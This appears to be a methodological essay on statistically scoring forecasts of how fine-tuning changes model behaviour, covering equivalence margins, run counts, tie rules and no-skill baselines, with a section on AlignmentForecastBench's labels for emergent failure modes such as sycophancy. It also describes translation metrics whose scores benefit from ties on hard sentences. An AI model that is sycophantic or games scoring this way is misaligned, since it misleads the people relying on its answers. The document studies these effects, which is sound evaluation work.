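*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) starts from a real case of this kind, in which Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model with two runs each. On a score from 0 to 1, the methods differed by 0.006, less than the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043. Given the noise in those runs, the experiment had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence even if the methods were identical. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken 12 runs per method.

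Their formula for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true change is zero requires roughly 17 × (s/δ)² runs per recipe, where s is the seed standard deviation and δ is the margin. With s = 2 and δ = 3, that is about 8 runs, or 9 after allowing for the uncertainty in s. With δ = 1, it is about 69. The noise affects the number of runs as much as the margin does. Knopov and Shvai studied 25 copies of the language model BERT, each trained from a different seed and then fine-tuned on several language tasks. Showing equivalence within 1 point of accuracy would take five runs per recipe on a task where the seed standard deviation was 0.2 points, and 636 on a task where it was 6.1 points.

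They also tested the formula on image classifiers, using ten matched pairs of runs for each of two comparisons (a different optimiser and a different activation function). With all ten pairs, both comparisons showed equivalence within 1 point. With only three pairs, between 3% and 7% of the possible choices of pairs would have shown equivalence. An evaluator with three seeds per recipe can therefore expect to miss most true cases of "no change".

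Knopov and Shvai simulated choosing the number of runs for an experiment from a pilot study with five runs per recipe, drawn from 1,000 real training runs. Two-thirds of the pilots led to an experiment that was too small, and the chance of showing equivalence was 60% to 66%, below the target of 80%. Replacing the estimated variance with the upper end of an 80% confidence bound raised that chance to between 78% and 80%, but required roughly 50% more runs in total.

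These calculations treat a training run as the unit. For two finished models, the unit is a test question, as with the error bars in the last section, and the same problem appears. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two methods of compressing a language model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The two versions scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of answers were right only with one method and 8.5% only with the other.

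Singh calculates that an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points would require 2,730 problems. That is too few, because the formula accounts for failure on only one side of the margin. With 2,730 problems the chance is about 60%, and by Lakens's formula an 80% chance requires about 3,780. The direction of a difference can also depend on the sample of text that both compression methods use to adjust the weights. This sample is small, and in 5 of Singh's 8 comparisons, drawing a different one changed which method scored higher.

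### A fourth label

Equivalence testing can establish "no change", but an evaluator also needs "up" and "down". Goeman, Solari and Stijnen (2010), in *Three-sided hypothesis testing*, proposed a procedure for clinical trials that tests all three at once. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, explain it with two intervals around the observed change:

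- "up" if the whole 95% interval is above +δ
- "down" if the whole 95% interval is below −δ
- "no change" if the whole 90% interval is between −δ and +δ
- inconclusive in every other case

The 95% interval for "up" and "down" is stricter because, when the true change is small, noise could push the result past either edge and make the label wrong. No further correction is necessary because only one of the three claims can be true.

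With ten seeds a side, s = 2 and δ = 3, an observed change counts as "up" if it exceeds 4.9 points and as "no change" if it is under about 1.4 points in size. Anything between is inconclusive, or "undetermined", Lakens's word for a result that shows neither a difference nor its absence. With three seeds a side, a change must exceed 7.5 points to count as "up", and every smaller change is undetermined.

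These rules require proof that a rise is large, but a forecaster who says "up" may only have predicted a rise. Isager and Fitzgerald point out that the evaluator can add a test against zero without losing power. Suppose the observed change with ten seeds a side is +2.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 4.4. The rise is real, and only its importance is unclear. The right label is "up" if the question was only about direction and "undetermined" if it was about a meaningful rise, so the forecaster needs to know which question is being asked.

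Without an "undetermined" label, a poor experiment looks like evidence of no change. In the invented set of 200 outcomes, 120 are labelled "no change". If each came from three runs a side with s = 2, the evaluator could not show that any of the 120 true changes was below 3 points. A forecaster who predicted "no change" for all 120 would still get full credit, mostly because the evaluator did too few runs. A separate label would reserve that credit for cases where the evidence supports "no change".

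One objection is that few outcomes would be left to score. With three runs a side and a true rise of 5 points, only about 6% of outcomes would clear 7.5 points and count as "up". Those would be the largest or luckiest changes, and a score based on them might not be very informative about the rest. Another objection is that "undetermined" describes the experiment, not the recipe. To predict it, a forecaster would have to know how many runs the evaluator did, and understanding training wouldn't help.

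Evaluators who get an inconclusive label are also tempted to run more seeds until they get an answer. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend collecting more data when a result is inconclusive, but someone who checks after every new seed and stops as soon as the result is conclusive will have an error rate above the stated 5%. Knopov and Shvai keep their pilot runs out of the final test for a similar reason. An evaluator who expects to add runs should set a schedule in advance and use thresholds that account for repeated checks.

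On balance, the evaluator should record "undetermined" as an outcome but not offer it to forecasters as an answer. Forecasters predict "up", "down" or "no change", and the evaluator reports for how many "no change" outcomes the experiment could show that any change was small. When each recipe has only one run, as is common, nearly every outcome would be labelled "undetermined", so the evaluator should keep only the other three labels and state that "no change" means "no change detected".

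### The labels in AlignmentForecastBench

AlignmentForecastBench, which Chen and colleagues built to test forecasts made from training data, has a carefully specified labelling rule. Each of its more than 5,000 questions is about one combination of model, fine-tuning dataset and failure mode, drawn from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

The researchers measure a failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. Before and after fine-tuning, they ask the model each question 20 times at a temperature of 1.0 and record how often it picks the misaligned answer. They label the case "emerged" only if the increase meets two criteria.

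Gate A is a one-sided paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 5% level. For each of the 200 questions, the researchers subtract the rate before fine-tuning from the rate after it. They rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and add up the ranks that belong to rises. If fine-tuning had no effect, rises and falls would get about equal shares of the total. The researchers chose this test over a t-test because the rates are far from normally distributed, with most at or near zero. With 200 paired questions, an average rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant, but they considered that too small to matter.

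Gate B therefore sets a floor, using benign controls like those in the last section. The researchers fine-tuned each model on six harmless sets of questions and answers, about education, health, geography, law, astronomy and music theory. The floor for a model and failure mode is

τ = μ + K × σ

where μ is the average change across the six harmless fine-tunes and σ is their standard deviation. Because the floor starts from μ and not from zero, a dataset gets no blame for drift that any fine-tuning would cause. With invented figures, if harmless data raised sycophancy by 1.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and K = 3, the average rise would have to exceed 2.2 points.

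Each model has its own multiplier K. For each of the 20 ways to split six datasets into two groups of three, the researchers calculated floors from one group and counted how often the other group wrongly crossed them. They chose the smallest K, from a grid between 0.1 and 16, that kept the average false-alarm rate at or below 5%, and froze it. The final floors use all six datasets, which makes them stricter than this procedure suggests. If drift follows a bell curve, a K that gives a 5% false-alarm rate with three datasets gives only about 1.3% with six. The researchers estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.76% on new harmless data.

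The test set contains 426 cases, which pair the five most capable models with datasets that the trained forecasters had not seen. The failure mode emerged in 95 of them, a base rate of 22%. The other 331 are labelled "not emerged", whether the failure mode stayed the same, rose by less than the floor or fell. This labelling suits a developer who only wants a warning about bad data. But a forecaster who expects a dataset to reduce sycophancy and one who expects it to do nothing would both give a low probability and get the same credit, so the benchmark can't measure skill at predicting falls.

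### How the forecasters did

Frontier language models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. Chen and colleagues measure how well forecasters rank cases using AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case that emerged than to a random case that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. The 17 language models they tested scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448. On a test set resampled so that half the cases emerged, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Fable 5 51.0%.

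The best forecaster split the problem into parts. One language model searched the dataset for bad patterns and wrote a short report, and another rated how coherently and how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression, trained on cases with weaker models, combined those ratings with how often the failure mode emerged in the training cases and how often the target model already showed it. This system had an AUROC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced set.

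Some of that success comes from knowing which failure modes are common. Using only the failure mode's frequency gives an AUROC of 0.713, higher than that of any frontier model given only the prompt, even though this frequency doesn't distinguish one dataset from another. Within a single failure mode, frequency alone gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, compared with 0.792 for the full system.

The system had a Brier score of 0.134. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the case emerged, 0 if not), so lower is better. Giving every case a probability of 22.3%, the test set's base rate, would score 0.173, so the system's error is about 23% lower. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals in its prompt, ranked cases almost as well (0.785), but its Brier score of 0.206 is worse than the constant forecast's.

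Part of that gap may come from differences in what the forecasters knew about the labels. Chen and colleagues described both gates to the language models in words but did not give them the value of τ. They argue that a developer wouldn't know it either, since finding it takes six fine-tuning runs and forecasting is meant to avoid such runs. But without it, a forecaster who correctly expects a rise of 1.5 points can't tell whether that rise will count. The logistic regression had some indirect information about the floors because it learned from labels that already reflected them. The researchers acknowledge this difference but did not test how much it matters.

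### How stable the labels are

To see whether more answers per question would change the labels, the researchers simulated new answers from each model's observed rates and applied both gates again, 400 times. About 2.2% of all labels flipped, as did 5.9% of the "emerged" labels. With four times as many answers, both figures fell to 0.5% or less. Most of the flips came from four cases with rises below 1 point, whose labels flipped 32% of the time.

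Small rises are fairly common among the "emerged" cases because the floor is close to zero for models that hardly drift. Excluding the harmless datasets, 15% of emerged cases across the benchmark rose by less than 1 point, so the researchers also tried stricter floors on the test set. The last column compares each Brier score with that of a constant forecast at the new base rate.

| Minimum rise | Cases that emerged | AUROC | Brier score | Error removed |
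|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond τ | 95 | 0.801 | 0.134 | 23% |
| 1 point | 90 | 0.792 | 0.132 | 21% |
| 2 points | 81 | 0.828 | 0.118 | 23% |

Chen and colleagues observe that stricter floors, if anything, improve the results. Nearly all of the improvement in the Brier score comes from the lower base rate, which also improves the constant forecast. The ranking may have improved slightly at 2 points. The table supports the conclusion that the system's success does not depend on the tiny rises.

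They also recalculated the floors without the health dataset, because it was both a source of the floors and part of the test set. Eight of the 426 labels changed to "emerged", and the results were almost the same.

None of these checks covers training noise. The simulated answers come from the same fine-tuned models, and the researchers report no repeated seeds. Gate A has the same limitation, because it compares one fine-tuned model with its baseline. Gate B includes some training noise, because each of the six harmless fine-tunes was a separate run. But in the last section's example, changed recipes were much noisier than the unchanged one, and emergent misalignment often differs between seeds. A floor based on harmless data could therefore be too low for the datasets that matter most.

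The 426 test cases also come from only 27 fine-tuned models, each measured on 15 or 16 failure modes. One unusual training run could change many labels at once, especially since the researchers find that a dataset that induces one failure mode usually induces several. They compute error bars by resampling the 426 cases as if they were independent, so the standard error of about 0.027 on the AUROC is probably too small. Resampling whole models would be better, and retraining even a few of them with new seeds would show how often labels change.

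### Labelling many outcomes at once

A 5% threshold produces more errors as the number of outcomes grows. In the invented set of 200 outcomes, noise could create up to 10 false moves on average, an eighth of the 80 moves in the set. If the evaluator compares single runs and uses a band of ±2s, noise could create about 31. The share of labelled moves that are false rises when real changes are rare. If only 10 of 200 recipes had any effect and the evaluator detected all 10, about half of the labelled moves would be false.

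The usual remedy is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false moves among the outcomes labelled as moves. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k whose p-value is no larger than q × k/m. The evaluator then labels the outcomes at positions 1 through k as moves. With q = 0.05, the expected share of false moves is at most 5%.

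*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies this procedure to 166 tests from 26 fine-tuning runs. The 77th smallest p-value, 0.0228, is below its limit of 0.05 × 77/166 = 0.0232, and no larger p-value falls within its own limit, so 77 tests remain significant. The paper treats all 166 tests as one family because readers see the whole set. The tests share questions and a starting model, so their errors are probably positively correlated, but the procedure is still valid in that case. If the p-values leave out seed variance, the correction does not make up for the omission.

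Correlation also makes false moves cluster. When many changes share one baseline, most experiments will have few false moves, but occasionally one will have many, nearly all in the same direction.

Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, each label depends on the other p-values in the set, so adding new outcomes can change old labels. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues test each case separately. The procedure can be used for a fixed set of outcomes, but for a growing benchmark it is simpler to keep a constant threshold, perhaps stricter than 5%, and report how many false moves to expect. With either method, a stricter threshold labels more real changes as "no change", which doesn't show that those changes are small.

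### Fixing the band in advance

The choice of band can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* tests ten pairs of language models for equivalence. With a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, 5 of the 10 pairs count as equivalent, and with a margin of 0.03 all 10 do. An evaluator who has seen the forecasts could pick the band that makes a favoured forecaster look better, perhaps without realising it. A wider band also raises the score of anyone who always answers "no change".

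Few researchers commit to a margin in advance. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model is equivalent to the original, and none had a pre-stated numerical margin.

A margin chosen after seeing the results can be informative if the researcher describes it correctly. For each expected null result, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margin that would contain the 90% interval. It calls these margins "exclusion bounds" because the data rule out larger effects, and it does not claim equivalence. One bound, ±0.427 standard deviations, is too wide to be useful, and the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

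*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets its smallest effect that matters at 5 percentage points and repeats its equivalence tests at 3 and 7. It justifies the 5 points on the grounds that such a difference would hardly affect anyone's choice when its stronger and weaker groups of models are 30 to 48 points apart. For a directional prediction, it would be better to base the threshold on how the result will be used, because that doesn't depend on the size of the other effects. If a developer would repair a dataset only when it raises sycophancy by 3 points or more, δ is 3 points whatever the experiment finds.

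The evaluator must fix the rule for setting the band and labelling outcomes before anyone scores a prediction. The rule includes the formula, the runs that will supply s, the number of seeds, the value of δ, any correction for multiple tests, and the treatment of undetermined outcomes. The band's width can still be unknown at this point, since s may come from reruns that haven't happened yet. Forecasters should see the rule before they answer, along with the threshold's value if it is known. When fixing the rule, the evaluator can also name one narrower and one wider band, then report the scores under all three.

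## Scoring up-or-down calls when the outcome is no change

A two-way call has to be "up" or "down", so it can't match the label when the outcome is "no change". In the invented set of 200 outcomes that happens 120 times. The predictor introduced with that set made these calls:

| Outcome | Called "up" | Called "down" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Down | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| No change | 75 | 45 | 120 |

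The predictor got the direction right for 55 of the 80 outcomes that moved. An evaluator can treat the other 120 in five ways:

- drop them, which leaves 55 right out of 80, or 68.75%
- count them as wrong, which gives 55 out of 200, or 27.5%
- give half credit for each, which gives 115 out of 200, or 57.5%
- count them as right, which gives 175 out of 200, or 87.5%
- ignore the noise band and score every call against the raw sign of the observed change, however small

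The score under the last rule depends on how many of the 120 small changes were rises, which the table doesn't show.

### What each rule assumes

An evaluator who drops the no-change outcomes is asking whether the forecaster knows the direction of a change, given that there is one. That is a sensible way to test understanding. But it discards 60% of the forecasts here, and a reader who sees only "68.75% accuracy" may imagine that the calls are right two times in three in ordinary use, where nobody knows beforehand which cases will move. The number of dropped cases should therefore appear next to the score. (A later section looks at published results that leave out small changes.)

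Counting no-change outcomes as wrong treats "up" as a claim that the score will rise noticeably. This suits a developer who commits resources based on each call, for instance by running every experiment the predictor marks "up". The predictor marked 120 cases "up", and only 35 of them rose. But the rule is harsh on a forecaster who had no way to answer "no change". And since every forecaster is marked wrong on the same 120 no-change cases, the rule can't identify one who would have correctly answered "no change" if allowed.

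The opposite rule fits some decisions well, though it sounds too generous. Suppose a developer chooses between two datasets by following the predictor's advice about which will give the higher score. If the datasets turn out equally good, either choice was fine. The only mistake that matters is picking the worse one, which would happen in 25 of the 200 cases in the invented set.

Half credit is based on the assumption that a change inside the band is equally likely to be up or down, so every call gets the average score of a random guess.

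If the small changes really are coin tosses, using the raw sign gives the same result on average, but the score depends more on luck. With 120 fair tosses, the predictor's score would usually land between 52% and 63%. Using the raw sign makes more sense when the band is based on the smallest effect that matters and there are enough runs to measure smaller changes reliably. For example, the small differences between languages in *NOLLI* were statistically significant, so correctly predicting their direction would have shown some knowledge.

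Scoring by raw sign can also change which forecaster scores higher. Suppose any further training causes a slight upward drift, so that 60% of the 120 small changes are rises. Suppose also that the predictor's calls on these changes are otherwise unrelated to their signs. The predictor's expected score is then 59%, while someone who always answers "up" gets 61%. The predictor scores higher under each of the other four rules. An evaluator who uses raw signs should therefore check for drift with benign controls first.

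### Why the skill stays the same

The scores differ so much because the tie rule moves the chance rate and the ceiling along with the score. Let p be the share of no-change outcomes, a the accuracy on the outcomes that moved, and c the credit for a call on a no-change outcome (0, ½ or 1). Then

score = (1 − p)a + cp

A coin-flipper is right about half of the moves and gets the same credit as everyone else on the rest:

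chance rate = (1 − p)/2 + cp

A perfect forecaster gets every move right, but still only c on each no-change outcome:

ceiling = (1 − p) + cp

The term cp is in all three expressions, so it disappears when we subtract one from another. What remains is

skill = (1 − p)(a − ½) / ((1 − p) × ½) = 2a − 1

Dropping the no-change outcomes amounts to setting p to zero, which leads to the same place. The predictor has a = 0.6875, so its skill is 0.375 whichever of the four rules the evaluator picks. (This ceiling takes the labels as correct. Noise in the labels lowers it, as a later section explains.)

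| Tie rule | Predictor | Coin | "Always up" | Ceiling | Skill | Skill using 50% and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 68.75% | 50% | 62.5% | 100% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Wrong | 27.5% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 0.375 | −0.45 |
| Half credit | 57.5% | 50% | 55% | 70% | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| Right | 87.5% | 80% | 85% | 100% | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The last column gives the skill scores an evaluator would get by assuming that chance is 50% and perfection is 100%, whatever the tie rule. The same calls then look much worse than a coin flip when ties count as wrong, and excellent when ties count as right. The coin flip itself would score −0.6 under the first rule and +0.6 under the second. The error is harder to notice with half credit because the chance rate really is 50%, but the highest possible accuracy on this set is 70%. Dividing by the distance to 100% instead of 70% reduces the skill score from 0.375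 to 0.15.

Comparing raw scores across test sets is risky for the same reason. If ties count as right, a forecaster who calls 75% of moves correctly scores 80% on a set where 20% of outcomes are no change, while one who flips a coin scores 85% on a set where 70% are.

A coin flip is also a weak baseline. In the invented set, rises outnumber falls by 50 to 30, so "always up" has a skill of 0.25 by the formula above without examining any dataset. An evaluator can use "always up" instead of the coin as the no-skill predictor. If it is right about a share b of the moves, the skill above it is (a − b)/(1 − b), again under all four rules. Here b is 0.625, so the skill is one sixth rather than 0.375, and it rests on five extra correct calls out of 80. The section on significance covers whether so small a lead could be luck.

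The cancellation depends on "up" and "down" earning the same credit when nothing changes. If the question is "Will sycophancy rise?" and the evaluator reads "down" as "no", every "down" call on a no-change outcome is correct and every "up" call is wrong. The predictor would then get 35 + 20 + 45 = 100 out of 200, no better than a coin flip, while "always down" would get 75%. AlignmentForecastBench has yes-or-no labels like this, because a failure mode either emerged or did not. If an evaluator converts up-or-down calls into answers to such a question, 2a − 1 no longer gives the skill.

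### Ties in the sign test

Statisticians met this problem in the sign test, which checks whether paired differences lean in one direction. A researcher counts the pluses and minuses and works out how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. John Arbuthnot used the test in 1710, and Hemelrijk (1952), in *A Theorem on the Sign Test When Ties Are Present*, calls it probably the oldest test in existence. It works for any experiment that compares the probabilities of two possible results, so right and wrong calls can serve as the pluses and minuses.

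Early advice on how the sign test should treat differences of exactly zero varied. Hemelrijk recounts that Dixon and Mood proposed in 1946 to count half of them as positive and half as negative, and that Dixon and Massey advised in 1951 leaving them out. *The sign test for paired data*, a teaching text, allows a third convention, which counts ties as minus signs on the grounds that equal scores are no evidence of a change. This third convention corresponds to marking up-or-down calls as wrong when the outcome is no change.

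In a hypothetical experiment with 9 pluses, 1 minus and 10 ties, leaving out the ties gives 9 pluses out of 10. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly gives 14 pluses out of 20, and a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Counting the ties as minuses gives 9 pluses out of 20, so the apparent effect disappears.

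Pluses lead by 8 whether the researcher drops the ties or splits them. But splitting treats the ten ties as ten more coin tosses, and a lead of 8 is less surprising in 20 tosses than in 10 because more tosses tend to produce larger leads by chance. Hemelrijk proved that dropping the ties gives the more powerful test at the same significance level. Any result that is significant after splitting the ties is also significant after dropping them, and the advantage in power grows with the share of ties.

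The loss of power comes from treating 200 half-credited calls as 200 coin tosses when only 80 outcomes could go either way, not from half credit itself. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* describes half credit as the common approach in the Mann–Whitney test, which takes one value from each of two groups and measures how often the second is larger.

 

That 2014 paper gives the tested quantity as P(X < Y) + ½P(X = Y), which is 0.5 when neither group tends to be larger. AUROC is the same quantity, so its chance rate stays at 0.5 no matter how many cases receive identical forecasts.

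Medical statisticians also distinguish the strength of the evidence from the size of the effect. *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020) covers trials that compare matched patients and record a win, a loss or a tie for the treatment. Its test statistic, (wins − losses)/√(wins + losses), does not include ties directly, but the paper notes that they can still change the effect size. In the invented set the predictor has 55 wins and 25 losses. Dividing the difference by the 80 moves gives a skill of 0.375. Dividing it by all 200 outcomes gives 0.15, the same figure that half credit produced with the wrong ceiling. That figure is wrong as a measure of skill, but it is a fair measure of how much a user gains overall when most changes do nothing.

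### Ties in machine-translation metrics

The closest parallel in AI is testing translation metrics, which are programs that score translations. Researchers take two translations of the same sentence and check whether the metric prefers the one that human raters scored higher. Often the raters scored them equally. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports ties in up to 53% of pairs, mostly because both translations were free of errors.

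WMT, an annual machine-translation conference, has run a contest for such metrics for well over a decade. Until 2020 its organisers dropped the pairs that humans had tied, but they repeatedly changed how they treated pairs that only the metric had tied. Let C be the number of pairs that the metric ranks as humans do, D the number it ranks the other way, and T the number that only the metric ties.

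| Years | Formula | Effect on the metric's own ties |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (C − D − T)/(C + D + T) | Wrong |
| 2013 | (C − D)/(C + D) | Dropped |
| 2014–2016 | (C − D)/(C + D + T) | Half credit |

Each formula equals twice the accuracy minus one under the rule in the last column, and the 2013 version is exactly 2a − 1. In 2021 and 2022 the organisers used Kendall's τ-b, a standard rank correlation with a more complicated correction for ties.

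These choices greatly affected metrics' scores and rankings. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied about 70% of the English–German pairs from 2022. When Deutsch and colleagues ranked 18 metrics on those data, GEMBA-GPT-4 came first by τ-b and 15th by the 2017–2020 formula. MaTESe, another metric with many ties, came second and 16th. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its score under the older formula from −0.46 to about 0.15, although random choices add no information about translation.

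Dropping cases can also be gamed. Kendall's τ-b is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and the organisers left such sentences out of the average. A metric could therefore improve its result by producing ties on the hard sentences. MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences, while that of another metric, Metric-X, covered 1,133. MaTESe had the higher average overall, but on the 773 sentences they shared, Metric-X scored higher, 0.296 to 0.281. Up-or-down calls avoid this problem as long as only the outcome determines which cases are dropped, but it can recur if forecasters may skip questions.

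Deutsch and colleagues have a deeper objection to dropping ties, which is that a metric then isn't penalized for separating items that humans scored as equal. In their example, humans scored six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets only one of the 15 possible pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets six pairs wrong because humans had tied them. Yet the 2013 formula gives the second metric a perfect score and the first only 0.78. The skill figure 2a − 1 has the same flaw, because it leaves out predictions of movement where nothing moved.

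Their alternative is to count all pairs and give credit for a tie only when the metric predicts one. Many metrics almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so a step called tie calibration treats any two scores closer than a threshold ε as tied. It picks the ε that gives each metric its highest accuracy on the test data. On the English–German data, Metric-X then came first with 60.5%. A constant metric, which ties every pair, got 53.4%, only 7.1 points lower.

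One objection to tie calibration is that it uses the correct answers in the test data to choose ε. Deutsch and colleagues reply that every metric gets the same help, but concede that they know of no way to prove their method fairer. The threshold also doesn't always carry over to new data. For Chinese–English, it transferred badly between 2021, when 23% of pairs were tied, and 2022, when 41% were. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) describes an extreme case in which all the human scores on a task are tied. The best ε can then be as wide as the metric's whole range, which makes every pair a correct tie. The paper avoids this by fitting one ε per metric across all tasks.

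Another objection comes from one of the method's inventors. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) argue that accuracy with tie calibration gives a trivial difference between two translations the same weight as a serious one. Part of their evidence comes from "sentinel" metrics, which Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* to check how metrics are scored. A sentinel lacks information needed to evaluate translations properly, so a high rank for one suggests a flaw in the scoring. A sentinel given only the translation, not the original sentence, ranked 6th of 26 under tie calibration. On another dataset, second and third rounds of human ratings, entered as if they were metrics, ranked only 5th and 8th.

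Dilanni and Deutsch instead correlate the size of the metric's differences with the size of the differences in human ratings. Under this method, the sentinel falls to 16th and the human ratings rise to first and second. Near-ties count for little, so no threshold is needed, but a single extreme value can distort the result. The same approach would work for training forecasts only if forecasters predicted the size of each change, not just its direction.

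Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, still used tie calibration to score metrics on individual passages. They report that sentinels ranked low throughout, as they should. Yet on passages with reference translations, the sentinel given only the translation scored 0.494, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 0.489 and Claude 4 at 0.352. Both language models were far better than the sentinel at ranking whole translation systems, so the passage-level result may reflect the scoring method as much as the models.

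For whole systems, Lavie and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how statistically certain the difference between two systems is in the metric's scores with how certain it is in the human scores. It ranked the entries much as plain pairwise accuracy did, but separated them into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10. Practice still varies elsewhere, and IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* uses τ-b for individual segments.

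The 2026 contest added a task with an explicit answer equivalent to "no change". Entrants label each passage as free of errors or not, and WMT (2026) scores them by the Matthews correlation, which is about zero for anyone who guesses. Its instructions require those who enter a numerical metric to supply their own threshold along with their scores. This addresses the complaint about fitting ε to the test data, and it is the better approach for training forecasts. If the evaluator wants to count a predicted rise of 0.3 points as "no change", the cut-off should be fixed before the results are in.

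### When the forecaster's own votes tie

Many forecasts combine several opinions, such as repeated answers from one language model or single answers from several. These votes can tie even when the outcome is clearly up or down. The method for combining votes is separate from the rule for scoring no-change outcomes, and it can matter just as much.

Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested whether AI advisors are more likely to be right when they agree. The study used 928 three-month forecasts of returns on 232 assets, mostly shares. Ten configurations of Google's Gemini models represented seven styles of investment analysis, and each style produced a predicted percentage return. Returns above +0.5% counted as up, returns below −0.5% as down, and anything between as flat. At least six of the seven styles agreed on the direction in 436 cases.

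Ramdowar first took the sign of the average forecast as the group's prediction. It was right 53.21% of the time when agreement was high and 44.11% when agreement was lower. The gap of 9.11 points had a 95% interval of 3.03 to 15.22, so agreement looked informative. A revision dated five days later added a second method, which uses the most common direction as the prediction. Accuracy was still 53.21% under high agreement but rose to 54.27% under lower agreement. High agreement no longer had an advantage, and the interval for the gap was −7.53 to 5.30.

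The majority vote and the average differ because an average gives large forecasts more weight. If five advisors predict +1% and two predict −6%, most of them say "up" but the average is −1%. The methods disagreed in 108 cases, all with lower agreement among advisors, and the majority was right in 50 more of those cases than the average. Agreement had seemed useful because the average did badly when advisors disagreed.

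The vote was tied in 27 cases, which can happen even with an odd number of advisors because there are three possible answers (seven votes can split 3–3–1). Ramdowar settled those cases by the sign of the average, which was right in only about 7 of the 27, judging from the published percentages. Leaving them out raises the accuracy under lower agreement to 55.91%. Counting them as wrong would reduce it to about 52.8%, which puts high agreement very slightly ahead again. All of these gaps are well within the noise, but a reader's conclusion could depend on which one they saw.

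The choice of method also determines whether the group beats a simple benchmark. Across all 928 cases, "always up" was right 50.75% of the time, the sign of the average 48.38%, and the vote roughly 53.8%. Ramdowar founded the company behind the advisors and discloses a commercial interest, though the added analysis weakens the case for relying on the advisors' agreement. The study was not preregistered, and its four periods overlap. The gap between high and lower agreement also varied widely between periods, from −2.99 to +17.18 points with the average and from −11.46 to +9.24 with the vote.

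An evaluator of training forecasts should decide in advance how to combine votes and how to treat tied votes. Dropping tied votes would let a forecaster avoid being scored on the hard cases, as happened with MaTESe. For two-way calls, a simple solution is to count a tied vote as half a correct call when the outcome moved, and to apply the ordinary tie rule when it didn't. This gives the forecaster what a coin toss would earn on average, and the formula for skill still holds. Reading a tied vote as "no change" would turn a two-way call into a three-way call, which has a different chance rate.

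## Scoring three-way calls against predictors with no skill

A forecaster who guesses "up", "down" or "no change" at random, with equal probability, is right one third of the time on average, whatever the outcomes are. Always saying "no change" also requires no skill, but it is right 60% of the time on the invented set of 200 outcomes.

Suppose a second predictor makes three-way calls on the same set:

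| Outcome | Called "up" | Called "no change" | Called "down" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 25 | 23 | 2 | 50 |
| No change | 18 | 90 | 12 | 120 |
| Down | 2 | 16 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 129 | 26 | 200 |

It gives the right label 25 + 90 + 12 = 127 times, an accuracy of 63.5%. That is nearly double one third, but always predicting "no change" would get only seven fewer calls right.

### Four predictors without skill

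An evaluator can compare the 63.5% with at least four predictors that never look at a dataset:

- uniform guessing, which picks each label a third of the time
- always giving the commonest label, here "no change"
- guessing at the predictor's own call rates, which are 22.5% "up", 64.5% "no change" and 13% "down"
- the base rate for each behaviour, which means giving each behaviour the label it has had most often in the past

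To find the score for guessing at the predictor's call rates, we multiply each call rate by the base rate of the same label and add the results: 0.225 × 0.25 + 0.645 × 0.60 + 0.13 × 0.15 = 0.463. The predictor would get this score on average if we randomly shuffled its 200 answers among the cases.

The last predictor's calls depend on which behaviour each outcome is about. Suppose 50 of the 200 invented outcomes concern sycophancy, and 35 of those are up, 13 no change and 2 down. The other 150 then contain 15 up, 107 no change and 28 down. Someone who says "up" for sycophancy and "no change" for everything else is right 142 times, or 71% of the time.

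With a ceiling of 100%, the same 127 correct calls have these skills:

| Predictor without skill | Chance rate | Skill of the three-way predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 33.3% | 0.45 |
| Guessing at the same call rates | 46.3% | 0.32 |
| Always "no change" | 60% | 0.09 |
| Commonest label for each behaviour | 71% | −0.26 |

The choice of baseline matters a great deal here because the three labels are not equally common. If they were, uniform guessing, a constant answer and shuffled answers would all score one third. Uniform guessing is the weakest baseline, and beating it mostly shows that the predictor accounts for how common "no change" is. Comparing with shuffled answers tests whether the calls are related to the outcomes at all. Always answering "no change" is a tougher baseline, because it tests whether the predictor is worth using for someone who wants the right label as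 often as possible.

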